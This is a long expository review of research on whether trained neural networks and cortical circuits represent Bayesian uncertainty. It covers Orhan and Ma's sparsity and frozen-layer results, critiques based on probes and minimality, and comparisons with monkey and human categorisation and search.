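A hidden unit's bias makes the shape of its tuning curve depend on gain. Suppose a rectified linear unit has a bias of 1, and its weighted input at a gain of 1 is 1 for its preferred stimulus, −1 for a nearby stimulus and −2 for a distant one. At a gain of 0.25, its responses are 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5, so it responds to all three stimuli. At a gain of 1.25, they are 2.25, 0 and 0, so it responds only to the preferred one. If the bias were zero, the responses would be 0.25, 0 and 0 at the low gain and 1.25, 0 and 0 at the high gain, which is the same curve multiplied by five.

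Narrower priors also caused sharpening in Quax and colleagues' estimation task, so an experimenter could not tell from sharpening alone whether the input had become more reliable or the stimulus more predictable.

### The readout objection

All of this depends on the output being a plain weighted sum. Orhan and Ma also trained networks for the three continuous tasks with an output that divides by the total hidden activity:

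$$\hat s=\frac{\sum_k w_k h_k}{\sum_k h_k}.$$

Doubling every hidden response now doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate stays the same and the hidden layer no longer has to compensate for gain. In these networks, the input weights were roughly symmetric around zero, and mean activity rather than sparsity carried the information about gain. In cue combination, the optimal estimate already has this form, so a hidden layer that pooled the two populations would be enough except near the edges of the stimulus range.

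A reviewer for Nature Communications asked whether this meant that "little meaning can be attached to this analysis", since nobody knows which decoder is appropriate. Orhan and Ma replied that the sparsity result depends on assuming a linear readout, but that this assumption was not wholly unrealistic because many earlier papers had made it.

The objection is largely right. The sparsity code results from both the task and the readout, and the popularity of linear readouts among researchers is weak evidence that the brain uses them. Divisive normalisation is also widely reported in the brain. In *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (Sriram, Li and colleagues, 2019), a linear decoder needed only about 50 to 100 neurons in mouse visual cortex to account for the animals' performance. That makes a linear readout plausible for judging orientation, but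 it doesn't rule out a normalising one. Even if the brain's readout is different, the simulations are still useful because they explain how a particular readout shapes the code that training produces.

The reviewer also asked how the code could depend on the task if an animal had learned two tasks and switched between them or did both at once. Orhan and Ma suggested that a separate group of neurons could signal the current task and switch the hidden layer between codes. They did not simulate this or address an animal doing both tasks at once. Switching seems feasible, though, because Quax and colleagues' classification network learned to use its cue to shift hidden biases from trial to trial, and in the worked example large biases alone kept the mean nearly steady.

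### Predictions for brain recordings

The networks lead to several predictions about cortical areas close to the decision, as opposed to areas that receive the sensory input:

- In gain-invariant tasks, raising the contrast should make population activity sparser, and the animal should perform better when activity is sparser.
- In gain-dependent tasks such as causal inference, information about reliability should appear in mean activity instead.
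- Across areas and tasks, a stronger link between uncertainty and sparsity should go with a weaker link between uncertainty and mean activity.
- Higher gain should sharpen the tuning of single cells in gain-invariant tasks and scale it in gain-dependent ones.

The third prediction is the most distinctive because other theories also link uncertainty to sparsity. In the model in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, greater uncertainty produces a burst of population activity because the system needs a more faithful response to limit its errors. *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* also predicts more activity under greater perceptual uncertainty in all the tasks it models. An experimenter who found only that activity was sparser when certainty was higher could not tell these accounts apart. Recording mean activity would help, because Orhan and Ma expect it to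 stay roughly constant in a gain-invariant task.

A direct test would use electrodes to record from a brain area close to the decision stage while the same animals perform both kinds of task, with contrast varied in each. No such experiment appears to have been published, and existing recordings test the predictions only indirectly.

Orhan and Ma say that researchers have already observed sharper tuning in three motion-sensitive areas of monkey cortex, MT, MST and MSTd. However, those studies varied motion coherence, and in Orhan and Ma's model of coherence the input neurons are already more sharply tuned at high coherence, because the flat baseline makes up less of their response. For MSTd, they cite the same recordings, by Morgan, DeAngelis and Angelaki, both as a basis for this input model and as support for the prediction about hidden units. Sharpening in these areas could therefore come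 from the stimulus rather than from learned negative weights.

Other recordings from motion areas give mixed results. According to *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, higher coherence makes MT cells fire more if they prefer the direction of motion and less if they prefer the opposite direction, which resembles sharpening. But in *A sensory-motor decoder that transforms neural responses in extrastriate area MT*, lower coherence reduced the height of speed tuning curves without shifting the preferred speed of most cells, which looks more like scaling. In the touch system, *Shape Invariant Coding of Motion Direction in Somatosensory Cortex* reports that coherence strengthened direction tuning only marginally in area 3b but substantially in area 1, a later stage. One would expect this if sharpening develops on the way to the decision, though stronger tuning is not necessarily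 narrower.

The evidence on sparsity comes mainly from the primary visual cortex of mice, an early visual area. Sriram and colleagues found extremely sparse and unreliable responses to stimuli at the threshold of perception, and reliable responses to longer, high-contrast stimuli. *Mouse V1 population correlates of visual detection rely on heterogeneity* likewise reports that activity rises with contrast. The input neurons in the simulations behave the same way, with many silent at low gain, so these results may not conflict with the prediction, though they appear to. Neither result reveals much about areas closer to the decision.

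*State-space kinetic Ising model reveals task-dependent entropy flow* comes closer to showing the predicted link with performance. When mice actively performed a visual task instead of passively viewing the images, neurons in the same area fired less and their activity became sparser. A measure of how unevenly this drop was distributed across neurons correlated with the animals' $d'$. But the study compared active with passive viewing rather than different contrasts, and average activity fell, whereas the prediction was that it would stay steady. Attention or motivation could explain the correlation without any change in how the cortex encodes gain.

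## Whether hidden layers hold a posterior or only the inputs

In cue combination and coordinate transformation, a network trained to minimize squared error only needs to output the posterior mean. It could do this optimally even if its hidden layer responded identically to a precise and a vague estimate of the same value. Orhan and Ma therefore tested whether their networks retained the width of the posterior anyway.

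### The frozen-layer experiment

In one experiment, a network was trained on two cues, and the weights and biases of its hidden layer were then fixed. This frozen layer was connected to a larger network that also received input from a third population of neurons, and only the rest of the larger network was trained to combine all three cues. The larger network received information about the first two cues only through the frozen layer.

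Suppose the first two cues fire 10 spikes in total, with an average of 2, and the third cue fires 10 spikes with an average of 5. The optimal estimate is 3.5. If the first two cues had fired 40 spikes with the same average, the optimal estimate would be 2.6. A frozen layer that kept only the estimate of 2 would send the same signal in both cases, so the larger network would have to give the same answer.

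The combined networks came close to the optimum, including when the frozen layer came from a network trained on coordinate transformation, where the layer has to supply the width of the posterior over the sum of two positions. The result also held for networks trained with absolute error. Orhan and Ma concluded that information about the widths was "to a large extent, preserved".

However, knowing the width improves the answer only slightly in this task. A network could keep only the mean of the first two cues and choose the best weight it can from the third cue's spike count. Its fractional RMSE would be only about 4% if all three gains took the usual five values, ignoring edge effects, and about 2% in both versions of the experiment if every count were fixed at its mean. Only scores very close to zero can therefore rule out a layer that has lost the width.

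### A layer that only copies

Kalburge and Lengyel's more basic objection is that a hidden layer of 200 units could copy all 100 spike counts and leave the other 100 units idle. Spike counts are never negative, so rectification passes them through unchanged. Such a layer would perform no inference, but it would still pass the test, because the larger network would receive all three cues in their original form and could learn to combine them optimally.

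The "readout fallacy" is the mistake of concluding that a circuit has computed a posterior because a decoder can compute one from its activity. The decoder may have computed the posterior itself, and the raw input always contains enough information for it to do so.

Orhan and Ma partly anticipated this. They wrote that the recoverability of uncertainty is "likely to be a generic property", since even a small number of random weighted sums can preserve the information in an input. By that reasoning, an untrained random layer might also pass the frozen-layer test. Yet their random networks did very badly at ordinary cue combination when they trained only the output weights. A layer can therefore contain the necessary information in a form that a simple readout cannot use. As a control, freezing a random layer and adding the third cue would show how much of the result depends on the first round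 of training.

### Sufficiency and minimality

Kalburge and Lengyel propose a stricter criterion. Let $\mathbf X$ be the input spikes, $z$ the quantity to estimate and $\mathbf r$ the hidden activity. The ideal code is

$$\mathbf r^\star=\arg\min_{\mathbf r} I(\mathbf X;\mathbf r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(z;\mathbf X\mid\mathbf r)\le\alpha ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\alpha$ is a small allowance. The constraint is sufficiency, which means that anyone who knows the hidden activity would learn almost nothing more about $z$ from the input itself. Minimality means that, among all codes that satisfy this constraint, the layer keeps as little information about the input as possible.

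Away from the edges of the stimulus range, the posterior depends only on the total spike count and the average preferred stimulus across spikes, so a minimal code would reduce 100 spike counts to the equivalent of two numbers. In the example from the start, neurons preferring −5, 0 and 5 fired 1, 4 and 3 spikes. Counts of 0, 6 and 2 have the same total and average, so they give the same posterior, and a minimal code would respond identically to both patterns. In cue combination, it would also discard which population each spike came from.

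Kalburge and Lengyel call a layer's representation a strong probabilistic representation if it encodes the posterior and irreversibly discards everything else. They call a representation weak if it keeps other details of the input but makes the posterior easy to read out with weighted sums. Both definitions apply to a particular circuit rather than to the whole brain, which could never discard everything except the posterior because the receptors in the eye preserve the raw input.

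### Probes and benchmarks

Mutual information is hard to estimate in neural networks, so Kalburge and Lengyel used probes instead. After training each network on its task, they trained other networks to recover the posterior and the inputs from its hidden activity.

The posterior probe had 512 hidden units and output a probability for each of about 210 narrow ranges of the stimulus (300 in the filtering task). Training minimised the divergence between this output and the true posterior. A linear version, without hidden units, tested whether weighted sums were enough to recover the posterior. The input probe had 200 hidden units and was trained to reconstruct the spike counts. A strong representation of the posterior should give a low loss on the posterior probe and a high loss on the input probe.

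They compared the results with two benchmarks. One was a copying network of the kind described above, with only its output weights trained. The other was a population code that they built by calculating the true log-posterior on each trial and solving for hidden activity that would encode it through a set of Gaussian tuning curves. This code contains little besides the posterior. But because they calculated it directly from the true posterior, it doesn't show that any training procedure could produce such a layer.

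They also marked with a line the loss of a "mean-oracle", a hypothetical model that gives the exact posterior mean but always the same variance. The line may be slightly misplaced, because their formula sets the fixed variance to the harmonic mean of the true variances. The harmonic mean minimises the divergence in one direction, but the probes minimise it in the other, where the best fixed variance is the arithmetic mean.

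### Results for cue combination and coordinate transformation

The posterior probe did well on the trained networks in both tasks, but so did the input probe. The hidden layers had clearly rearranged their inputs but compressed them no more than the copying network had. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, a 2025 conference abstract on the same two tasks, states that the networks "encode Bayesian posteriors in their hidden layer activities" but fail to compress their inputs.

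This largely confirms the limited claim Orhan and Ma made about their frozen layers. It is probably better evidence for that claim than their own experiment, because the posterior probe has to reproduce the posterior's width on every trial, whereas knowing the width improves performance on the third-cue test only slightly. The remaining disagreement is about whether a layer that holds the posterior alongside most of the input should be called probabilistic.

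The exception was extrapolation, where training used only the two lowest gains. In cue combination especially, the posterior became easy to recover early in training, but the layer then lost information and ended up resembling the mean-oracle. It still supported a good estimate of the stimulus but no longer tracked how uncertain that estimate was from trial to trial. The networks' answers remained fairly accurate at the new gains, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss.

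Shrinking the hidden layer forced it to compress its inputs and made the network's answers worse. The layer lost information about uncertainty as well as irrelevant detail.

The linear probe gave different results in the two tasks, for a reason that follows from the optimal rules. In cue combination, the log-posterior at each stimulus value is a weighted sum of spike counts plus a constant, so even a copying layer lets a linear probe recover it. The trained networks were easy to read linearly throughout training, which is therefore no evidence of learning. In coordinate transformation, the posterior variance is

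$$v_1+v_2=\sigma_f^2\left(\frac1{R_1}+\frac1{R_2}\right),$$

and no weighted sum of spike counts can produce these reciprocals. Here the trained networks' code was more linear than the copying network's but less so than the constructed code. However, the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks, so there is little sign that training made the posterior easier to read.

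### Results for recurrent filtering

Tracking uncertainty is more useful in the recurrent network, because the best weight for each new measurement depends on how uncertain the previous estimate was. For this task, Kalburge and Lengyel trained separate input probes to recover the current measurement and those from 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps earlier. Their copying benchmark stored the last 13 measurements, and the network had the same number of hidden units.

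The network discarded some information about its inputs, especially older ones, but less than an optimal filter would. The posterior was also considerably harder to recover from the network than from either benchmark. Both measures worsened during training, even as the network learned its task. With only 5 hidden units, too few to store all the relevant measurements, the network still estimated the stimulus well but encoded uncertainty no better than a copying network of limited size.

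The partial compression is weak evidence of Bayesian computation, because any good filter gives old measurements little weight. At the highest noise level, the optimal filter multiplies a measurement's weight by about 0.47 at each later step, so after seven steps about 0.5% of the original weight remains.

The poor recovery of the posterior is the strongest evidence against the claim that these networks represent uncertainty. But it comes from a task with Gaussian noise, where, as calculated earlier, a filter with a fixed weight comes within 3% of the optimal RMSE. Once the filter has settled, and if the noise is known, the posterior's standard deviation varies with the noise level from about 0.42 to 0.69, but ignoring this variation barely increases a network's squared error. Running the posterior probe on a network trained on Orhan and Ma's Poisson version of the task, where ignoring reliability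 increases the error more, would test their claim much more directly.

### What training rewards

Ordinary training doesn't favor discarding information in the hidden layers, because the loss depends only on the output and the output weights can cancel irrelevant detail. A layer with 200 units also has ample capacity to keep that detail. Random weighted sums already preserve much of the input, so a network can learn the task by adjusting its initial weights without compressing. A failure to compress is therefore expected whether or not the network computes anything resembling a posterior.

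If training did favour compression, the hidden layers would probably discard the posterior's width as well as the pattern of individual spikes, because the loss in the feedforward tasks depends only on the posterior mean. A layer that kept only what the task required would resemble the mean-oracle. That may be why the extrapolation network resembled it, and why small hidden layers lost information about uncertainty. The minimality criterion requires a layer to keep the width and discard the rest, but training on correct answers doesn't reward a layer for doing either.

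Whether a hidden layer meets the criterion also depends on which posterior the researcher chooses. In coordinate transformation, the layer might hold a full posterior for each of the two positions, and the output unit could then add their means. This would be a sensible Bayesian procedure, but the layer would respond differently to positions of 1.25 and −3 than to positions of 0 and −1.75, even though both pairs have the same sum. It would therefore satisfy minimality for the pair of positions but fail it for the sum. Because these networks have only one hidden layer, they may do the final step of discarding information at the output.

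Probe results also depend on how powerful the probes are. Kalburge and Lengyel deliberately used large ones, which are good at detecting whether information is still present. A later circuit with fewer units might be unable to extract the same detail, and would then be unaffected by it. They acknowledge this and leave the effect of probe size for future work. Plotting input-probe loss against probe size would help to settle whether the leftover detail is easy or hard to extract.

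### What compression would buy

A compressed posterior is valuable mainly because other circuits can reuse it. Suppose a later network learns to combine a third cue with the output of a layer that encodes only the posterior. If the first two cues then become unreliable in a new way, such as through low motion coherence rather than low contrast, the later network can keep its weights as long as the layer still encodes the correct posterior. If the layer copied the input spikes instead, the later network would have to learn how low coherence changes those spikes, and every other network that used the layer would have to learn this separately.

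Lippl and colleagues make this argument with the example of judging a car's speed in rain or darkness. An animal that represents rain and darkness separately has to learn how to respond to each combination in every task.

But a minimal code can also discard information that a later task needs. Suppose each of two populations fires 10 spikes, with averages of −4 and 4. For cue combination, the posterior is the same as if both averages were 0, so a minimal code would represent the two cases identically. A later circuit could not then use the disagreement between the cues to infer whether they shared a cause. A copying layer would preserve that disagreement. Kalburge and Lengyel include the weak definition because they recognise that discarding information may be unwise when future tasks are unknown.

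In the original frozen-layer experiment, the later network's own training could make up for a poor code. A modified version could measure the practical benefit of the trained layer. Researchers could attach the third cue to a trained layer, a copying layer and a constructed population code, train the later network on only a few examples or gains, and compare the three on new gains. If the later network learned faster or generalised better with the trained layer than with the copying layer, the trained layer would have transformed its inputs usefully, regardless of what a large probe could still recover from it.

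### Other definitions of a probabilistic representation

If neural activity counts as probabilistic whenever an observer could infer a posterior from it, then all neural activity is probabilistic. Lippl and colleagues call this unwanted conclusion "pan-probabilism". They give the example of a single neuron whose firing rate is proportional to a car's speed. The neuron appears to represent only a single value, but a later observer who knew its noise could calculate a distribution over speeds from its firing rate.

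Their own definition combines source invariance with probabilistic transfer. A source-invariant layer responds to the amount of uncertainty, regardless of its cause. In coordinate transformation, counts of 5 and 20 give the same posterior variance as counts of 8 and 8, since $1/5+1/20=1/8+1/8$. If the posterior mean is also the same, a source-invariant layer should respond similarly to both pairs. A layer that tracks the total spike count, as the sparsity code may do, would respond differently to them, because the totals are 25 and 16.

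Source invariance, unlike strict minimality, comes in degrees. Lippl and colleagues think one population could plausibly encode both uncertainty and the variables that cause it, such as contrast. They suggest training a decoder on one source of uncertainty and testing it on another, and checking whether uncertainty is easier to decode than its sources. By this standard, a layer could still qualify even if a powerful probe can recover the input from it.

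But the frozen-layer experiment doesn't meet their transfer criterion, because the later network learned the three-cue task from examples and didn't have to apply existing knowledge of uncertainty to a new task. The new task was also cue combination, which they don't accept as a test for probabilities.

Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, list four criteria: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They emphasise that uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs and depends on its assumptions. A probe trained to recover the ideal observer's posterior could therefore do badly on a network that represents its own uncertainty consistently but has slightly wrong assumptions. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give formulas for three of the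 criteria. Wei Ji Ma is an author of both papers and of the 2017 study.

For a feature $s$, a response $r$ and other features $n$, the formulas are

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\quad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)},\quad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of variability in bits. Suppose a feature has four equally likely values, which is 2 bits, and the response has 16 equally likely patterns, which is 4 bits. If each pattern identifies the feature exactly, sensitivity is 1 but specificity is only 0.5. Sufficiency resembles high sensitivity to the posterior, and minimality resembles high specificity.

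With the posterior as the feature and the two gains as the nuisance, minimality is much stricter than invariance, because it also requires the layer to remove random detail unrelated to gain. On a trial with ten spikes, a layer that copies its input carries more than 20 bits beyond the posterior, almost all of it about which particular neurons fired. Identifying one of 25 gain pairs takes at most 4.6 bits, so the copying layer's invariance to gain is at least about 0.77, which is fairly high for a layer that does no computation. Pohl and colleagues don't expect perfect specificity from real neurons, whose responses always include noise and unrelated internal activity.

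The remaining criterion, functionality, requires evidence that later processing uses the information. Correlations and decoders can't establish this on their own, and Pohl and colleagues regard direct intervention as particularly strong evidence. Their examples include experiments in which stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys changed the direction of motion the animals reported. The equivalent experiment is easy in an artificial network. Researchers could alter a filtering network's hidden activity so that the probe reads a wider posterior with the same mean, then check whether the network gives more weight to the next measurement. In a feedforward network trained only to report the mean, the width has no function.

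The definitions disagree even about a layer that copies its inputs exactly:

| Criterion | What the layer must do | Does a copying layer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-layer test | Let a later network learn to use the posterior width | Yes |
| Weak representation | Make the posterior readable by weighted sums | In cue combination, but not in coordinate transformation |
| Strong representation | Keep the posterior and discard the other input details | No |
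| Source invariance | Respond alike to equal uncertainty from different sources | No |
| Probabilistic transfer | Support correct use of new levels of uncertainty in a new task, without training at those levels | Not by itself |
| Functionality | Carry information that later processing uses | Depends on the later network |

### Posterior or likelihood

A hidden layer may encode only the likelihood even when a probe can decode the posterior from it. With a flat prior, the likelihood and the posterior have the same shape, so a layer that encodes one appears to encode the other. Both studies of hidden layers kept the prior fixed, so their probes could not distinguish between the two.

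*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) proposes using two contexts with different priors. A population that encodes the likelihood should respond to a given stimulus the same way in both contexts, whereas one that encodes the posterior should respond differently. The paper's measure, the information gap, is the expected difference in performance between a likelihood decoder and a posterior decoder.

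Suppose the prior probability of a class is 0.8 in one context and 0.2 in the other, and the evidence on a trial is neutral. The correct posterior then equals the prior, 0.8 or 0.2. A likelihood code responds identically in both contexts, so if they are equally common, the best estimate a posterior decoder can give is 0.5, which loses 0.278 bits on such trials. A likelihood decoder loses nothing, because the researcher combines its output with the known prior afterwards.

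A posterior code is harder to identify than a likelihood code because only cases in which different evidence happens to produce the same posterior contribute to the information gap. For example, a posterior of 0.5 could result from 4-to-1 evidence against the class in the first context or 4-to-1 evidence for it in the second. A likelihood decoder would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it could not be right in both. In Kuo and Walker's simulations with Poisson neurons, the gap was up to ten times smaller for posterior codes than for likelihood codes.

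The priors must differ enough to change the responses but overlap enough for the same stimuli to occur in both contexts. For low-contrast gratings, Kuo and Walker recommend Gaussian priors about 30° apart with standard deviations of about 20°. They also analysed 169 recording sessions from the Allen Brain Observatory, all with a single flat prior. The two decoders' performance did not differ significantly (average difference 0.0024, p = 0.63). Their theory predicts this result for a single flat prior under either code, so these recordings can't distinguish the two codes.

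The network that Quax and colleagues trained with a cue to the prior would suit this kind of test. The cue changed the hidden units' biases, so the same spikes could produce different hidden activity in the two contexts. That rules out a pure likelihood code, but this result was almost inevitable because the cue could reach the output only through the hidden units.

### Networks trained to represent posteriors

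Researchers have also trained recurrent networks directly to represent posteriors. In one such model of visual cortex, the network's activity fluctuates over time, and training adjusts the network until the mean and covariance of this activity match those of an ideal observer's posterior. After training on a single image patch at five contrasts, the network came close to the correct means and covariances for 500 new patches, including some with several dominant orientations.

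A control network with the same architecture, trained to match only the posterior means, had nearly the same variability across stimuli. This resembles the extrapolation result in cue combination, where a network rewarded for estimating the mean stopped tracking the posterior's width. However, the control network might still have carried information about uncertainty in its average activity. The fully trained network learned from exact posteriors, so its success shows that a recurrent circuit can represent uncertainty when the training objective requires it, but not that it would learn to do so from correct answers alone.

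## Comparisons with monkeys and people

Animals fall short of the Bayesian optimum in particular ways, so the trained networks can also be tested on whether they fall short in the same ways. Many procedures can give nearly optimal answers, but fewer would make the same errors as an animal, in the same order, while learning the task. If a network did, that would be some evidence that the animal learns in a similar way.

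### Categorisation in two species

In *Trial-to-trial, uncertainty-based adjustment of decision boundaries in visual categorization*, Qamar and colleagues (2013) gave people and monkeys the task with one narrow and one broad class. The contrast changed from trial to trial, and both species moved their decision boundaries outward when the stimulus was noisier, as the optimal observer does.

Simpler rules nevertheless described the choices of both species better than the optimal rule did. A linear rule sets the boundary at a constant plus a multiple of the noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the measured orientation. A quadratic rule uses $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$, and a third rule keeps the boundary fixed.

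The linear and quadratic rules can come very close to the optimal one. In this comparison, the classes have variances of 9 and 144, as in the earlier example, and both simple rules match the optimal boundary at noise levels of 1 and 5:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Optimal boundary | Linear rule | Quadratic rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | ±5.4 | ±5.4 | ±5.4 |
| 3 | ±6.6 | ±6.8 | ±6.3 |
| 5 | ±8.3 | ±8.3 | ±8.3 |
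| 10 | ±12.6 | ±11.9 | ±17.3 |

At a noise level of 3, the two simple rules give different answers on only about 3% of trials, and each lowers accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points. An observer can therefore follow the "wrong" rule and still perform almost optimally. The fitted rules also have adjustable constants, so a Bayesian observer who slightly misjudged the widths of the classes might look more like a linear observer than an optimal one.

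The shift is better established than the rule behind it. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports the same outward shift in a similar task, in both of the groups it compared. Boundary estimates across seven contrasts gave strong evidence that the groups adjusted their boundaries to a similar degree.

### Monkey L and its simulated counterparts

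Orhan and Ma used the data from one of Qamar and colleagues' animals, monkey L, to test whether a network would learn the task as the monkey had. They gave a network the same sequence of trials, with input noise matched to the noise estimated for the animal. Unlike the networks in their main simulations, this one updated its weights after every trial. Its learning rate fell over time according to

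$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_0}{1+\gamma t},$$

where $t$ is the trial number. They chose $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$ to fit the monkey's learning curve.

The resulting curves matched well, but this is weak evidence that the two learned in the same way. A curve that rises and then levels off is easy to fit with two adjustable numbers, and the matched noise already limits how high the network's accuracy can go. The curves also show cumulative accuracy, the proportion correct on all trials so far, which smooths out sudden changes. If a learner guessed for 1,000 trials and then jumped to 75% correct, its curve would rise gradually after the jump, reaching 70% after 5,000 trials.

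The order in which different rules best fitted the choices is a better test, because Orhan and Ma did not tune the network to reproduce it. They compared the rules by the Akaike information criterion, which favours rules that predict the choices well with few adjustable parameters. The quadratic rule fitted monkey L's choices best early in training, and the linear rule fitted them best later. Across 50 simulated learners with the same noise and learning-rate settings, the quadratic rule was also most often the best fit at first, and the linear rule later overtook it.

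The match between the networks and the monkey is suggestive, but it comes from one animal. If the quadratic and linear rules were the only serious candidates, the networks would have had an even chance of matching the monkey's order. Monkey A also completed the experiment, but Orhan and Ma left it out because they had only part of its data and needed every trial to estimate a learning curve. The 50 simulated learners show how much the networks vary, which leaves open whether other monkeys would follow the same course.

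Other kinds of learner might also produce this sequence. In the table, the linear rule stays much closer to the optimal boundary at high noise than the quadratic rule. If monkey L experienced a similarly wide range of noise, any learner that gradually approached the optimum might come to look more linear. An alternative learner could estimate the width of each class from examples and then apply Bayes' rule. Training it on the same trials, with the same freedom in its learning rate, would show whether the sequence is specific to networks trained on their errors.

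### People learned faster than the networks

The same approach failed for people. Orhan and Ma compared the average performance of the six people who completed Qamar and colleagues' main experiment with that of 30 networks with input noise set to the human average. The people consistently did better, and the networks did not reproduce their learning curves.

Using one average noise level for all the networks probably doesn't explain the gap. With the class widths used above, an optimal observer is right on 78.3% of trials at a noise level of 1 and 68.4% at a noise level of 5, an average of 73.4%. At a noise level of 3, it is right on 73.7%. Differences in noise between people would therefore slightly lower their average compared with the networks.

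Orhan and Ma suggest that the instructions gave people a head start. Before the experiment, the researchers told them about the task and showed them examples of each class. A person could therefore begin with a rough rule, such as "close to the centre means the narrow class". The network had to learn from feedback that orientations far to either side belonged to the same class.

Another possible explanation is that people had encountered similar tasks or stimuli before. Familiarity with tilted lines can't be the whole explanation, because monkeys also see edges of every orientation, yet the networks could still match monkey L. Experience with sorting things into categories or learning from instructions would distinguish people from monkeys more clearly.

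Orhan and Ma also suggest that people may have more powerful learning machinery than these networks, which would let them learn faster and generalise better. All three explanations could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Researchers could test the first by giving people only the feedback that the monkeys received, with no description or examples. If people's early advantage disappeared, the instructions would be its likely cause. They could test the role of visual experience by training a network to estimate orientation before it started the categorisation task.

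### Whether more practice would make animals optimal

Because the networks improve with training, Orhan and Ma propose that some suboptimal behaviour in experiments results from too little practice. They chose categorisation to examine this idea because its classes are arbitrary, so subjects are less likely to have learned them in everyday life, whereas they may already have years of practice at cue combination.

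The results from monkey L are compatible with this explanation, since networks trained on the same number of trials departed from the optimal rule in similar ways. But the results don't show that the monkey would have become optimal with more trials. Its best-fitting rule changed from quadratic to linear, and a further change to the optimal rule would have been much stronger evidence.

Such a change could be very slow. In the example above, moving from the linear rule to the optimal one at a noise level of 3 would improve accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points, or one extra correct answer in roughly 5,000 trials. Feedback about errors would therefore do almost nothing to encourage the change. An animal could keep using a linear rule for a very long time even if it learned exactly as the network does.

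The human data are harder to explain this way. People outperformed the networks, yet simpler rules fitted their choices better than the optimal rule did. They might have needed more practice, but we can't estimate how much from the networks' learning curves.

### Errors that training for accuracy does not produce

Some animal errors may not appear at all in networks trained for accuracy. *Setting Up for Failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) studies a memory task in which the subject sees two coloured items and, after a delay, reports the colour of the one indicated by a cue. People and monkeys sometimes report the colour of the other item, which psychologists call a swap error. In the recordings used for comparison, monkeys made swap errors on roughly 10% of trials.

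Networks trained to report the correct colour did not make swap errors. Placing the items closer together than in training, or adding more noise inside the network, did not produce them either.

The loss function helps explain why. Suppose a network is 90% certain which item the cue indicates, and the two colours are 120° apart on a colour wheel. The network reports a colour as a point on a plane, and the average of the two colours' positions, weighted by their probabilities, minimizes the expected squared error. The direction of that point is about 6° from the more probable colour. The network would be slightly wrong on every trial, whereas an animal that makes swap errors is usually right and occasionally wrong by 120°.

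Radmard and colleagues instead trained networks to reproduce a distribution of responses that included swap errors. It is unsurprising that the networks then made those errors, but they also resembled monkey prefrontal cortex in a way that training had not directly required. In the recordings, the activity patterns for the two items' colours lay in planes that were perpendicular before the cue and parallel after it. Networks trained on realistic errors reproduced this sharp and lasting change, but networks trained for accuracy did not fully do so.

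This evidence bears only indirectly on the perceptual tasks, because it comes from a memory task and the training responses came from a statistical model that the researchers had adjusted by hand, not from real subjects. It does suggest that the networks may not resemble monkey L in every kind of error. In categorisation, incomplete training can easily produce a misplaced boundary, which is a small departure from the optimum. A swap error is a different kind of response, and training to minimise squared error discourages it.

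### How people search

People come closer to the optimum in visual search than in categorisation. Ma and colleagues found that people were near-optimal at detecting a target even when the reliability of each item changed unpredictably from trial to trial. This was true whether the distractors were identical or varied, and whether reliability depended on contrast or on the items' shape.

This test is demanding because reliability varies across items. In the earlier display, one item matches the target and three are at right angles to it. The probability that the target is present is 0.63 if the matching item is reliable ($K=6$) and the others are unreliable ($K=1$), but 0.35 if the reliabilities are swapped. The measured orientations are the same in both cases, so an observer who ignored reliability would give the same answer to both and be suboptimal on one of them.

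However, search can be near-optimal without the optimal rule. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, tested people on brief displays with well-separated target locations, where simple, fixed decision rules came close to optimal performance. A network and a person could therefore both score near the optimum while using different rules, neither of them Bayesian. This is less likely in Ma and colleagues' task, because an observer using a fixed rule cannot adjust to which items are reliable unless the evidence at each location already reflects its reliability.

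The people in Zhang and Geisler's experiment did slightly better than the benchmark that was supposed to be optimal, so the benchmark can't have been exact. Part of the explanation is that the benchmark was based on the assumption that information from different locations was statistically independent, whereas neural activity is correlated across locations. Correlated noise can help an observer compare locations. For example, if the noise at each of two locations has a variance of 1, the difference between the two noise values has a variance of 2 when they are independent but only 1 when their correlation is 0.5.

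In comparisons with people, researchers have to infer the noise inside the person, which they don't have to do in the network simulations. A wrong assumption about that noise can make the person look better or worse at the task than they are.

People also perform far below the optimum when search requires them to plan eye movements. Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, used a search display with three items. The best eye-movement strategy changed abruptly when the items' spacing or size passed a critical value, but no observer changed strategy. A network that learned the optimal strategy on this task would be a poor model of human behaviour.

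### Changing the task without retraining

A person who can find a target among four items can usually look for a different target, or search among six items, without learning the task again. Orhan and Ma acknowledge that their networks can't do this. The networks would need wholesale retraining if the target, the distractors or the number of distractors changed, or if the delay in a short-term memory task changed length.

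To handle a fifth item, the search network would need 20 more input neurons, whose weights would be untrained. The target's orientation is not an input, so the network has to store it in its weights. A Bayesian observer would only need to include another local likelihood ratio in the average for a fifth item, or replace the target orientation in the formula for a new target.

Removing an item should harm performance less. A silent location gives no evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the other three ratios average more than 1, the average of all four is also more than 1, although closer to 1. A network that had learned the four-item rule exactly would therefore still choose correctly with three items, but with too little confidence. A trained network only approximates that rule, and its approximation might fail for a location that is always silent.

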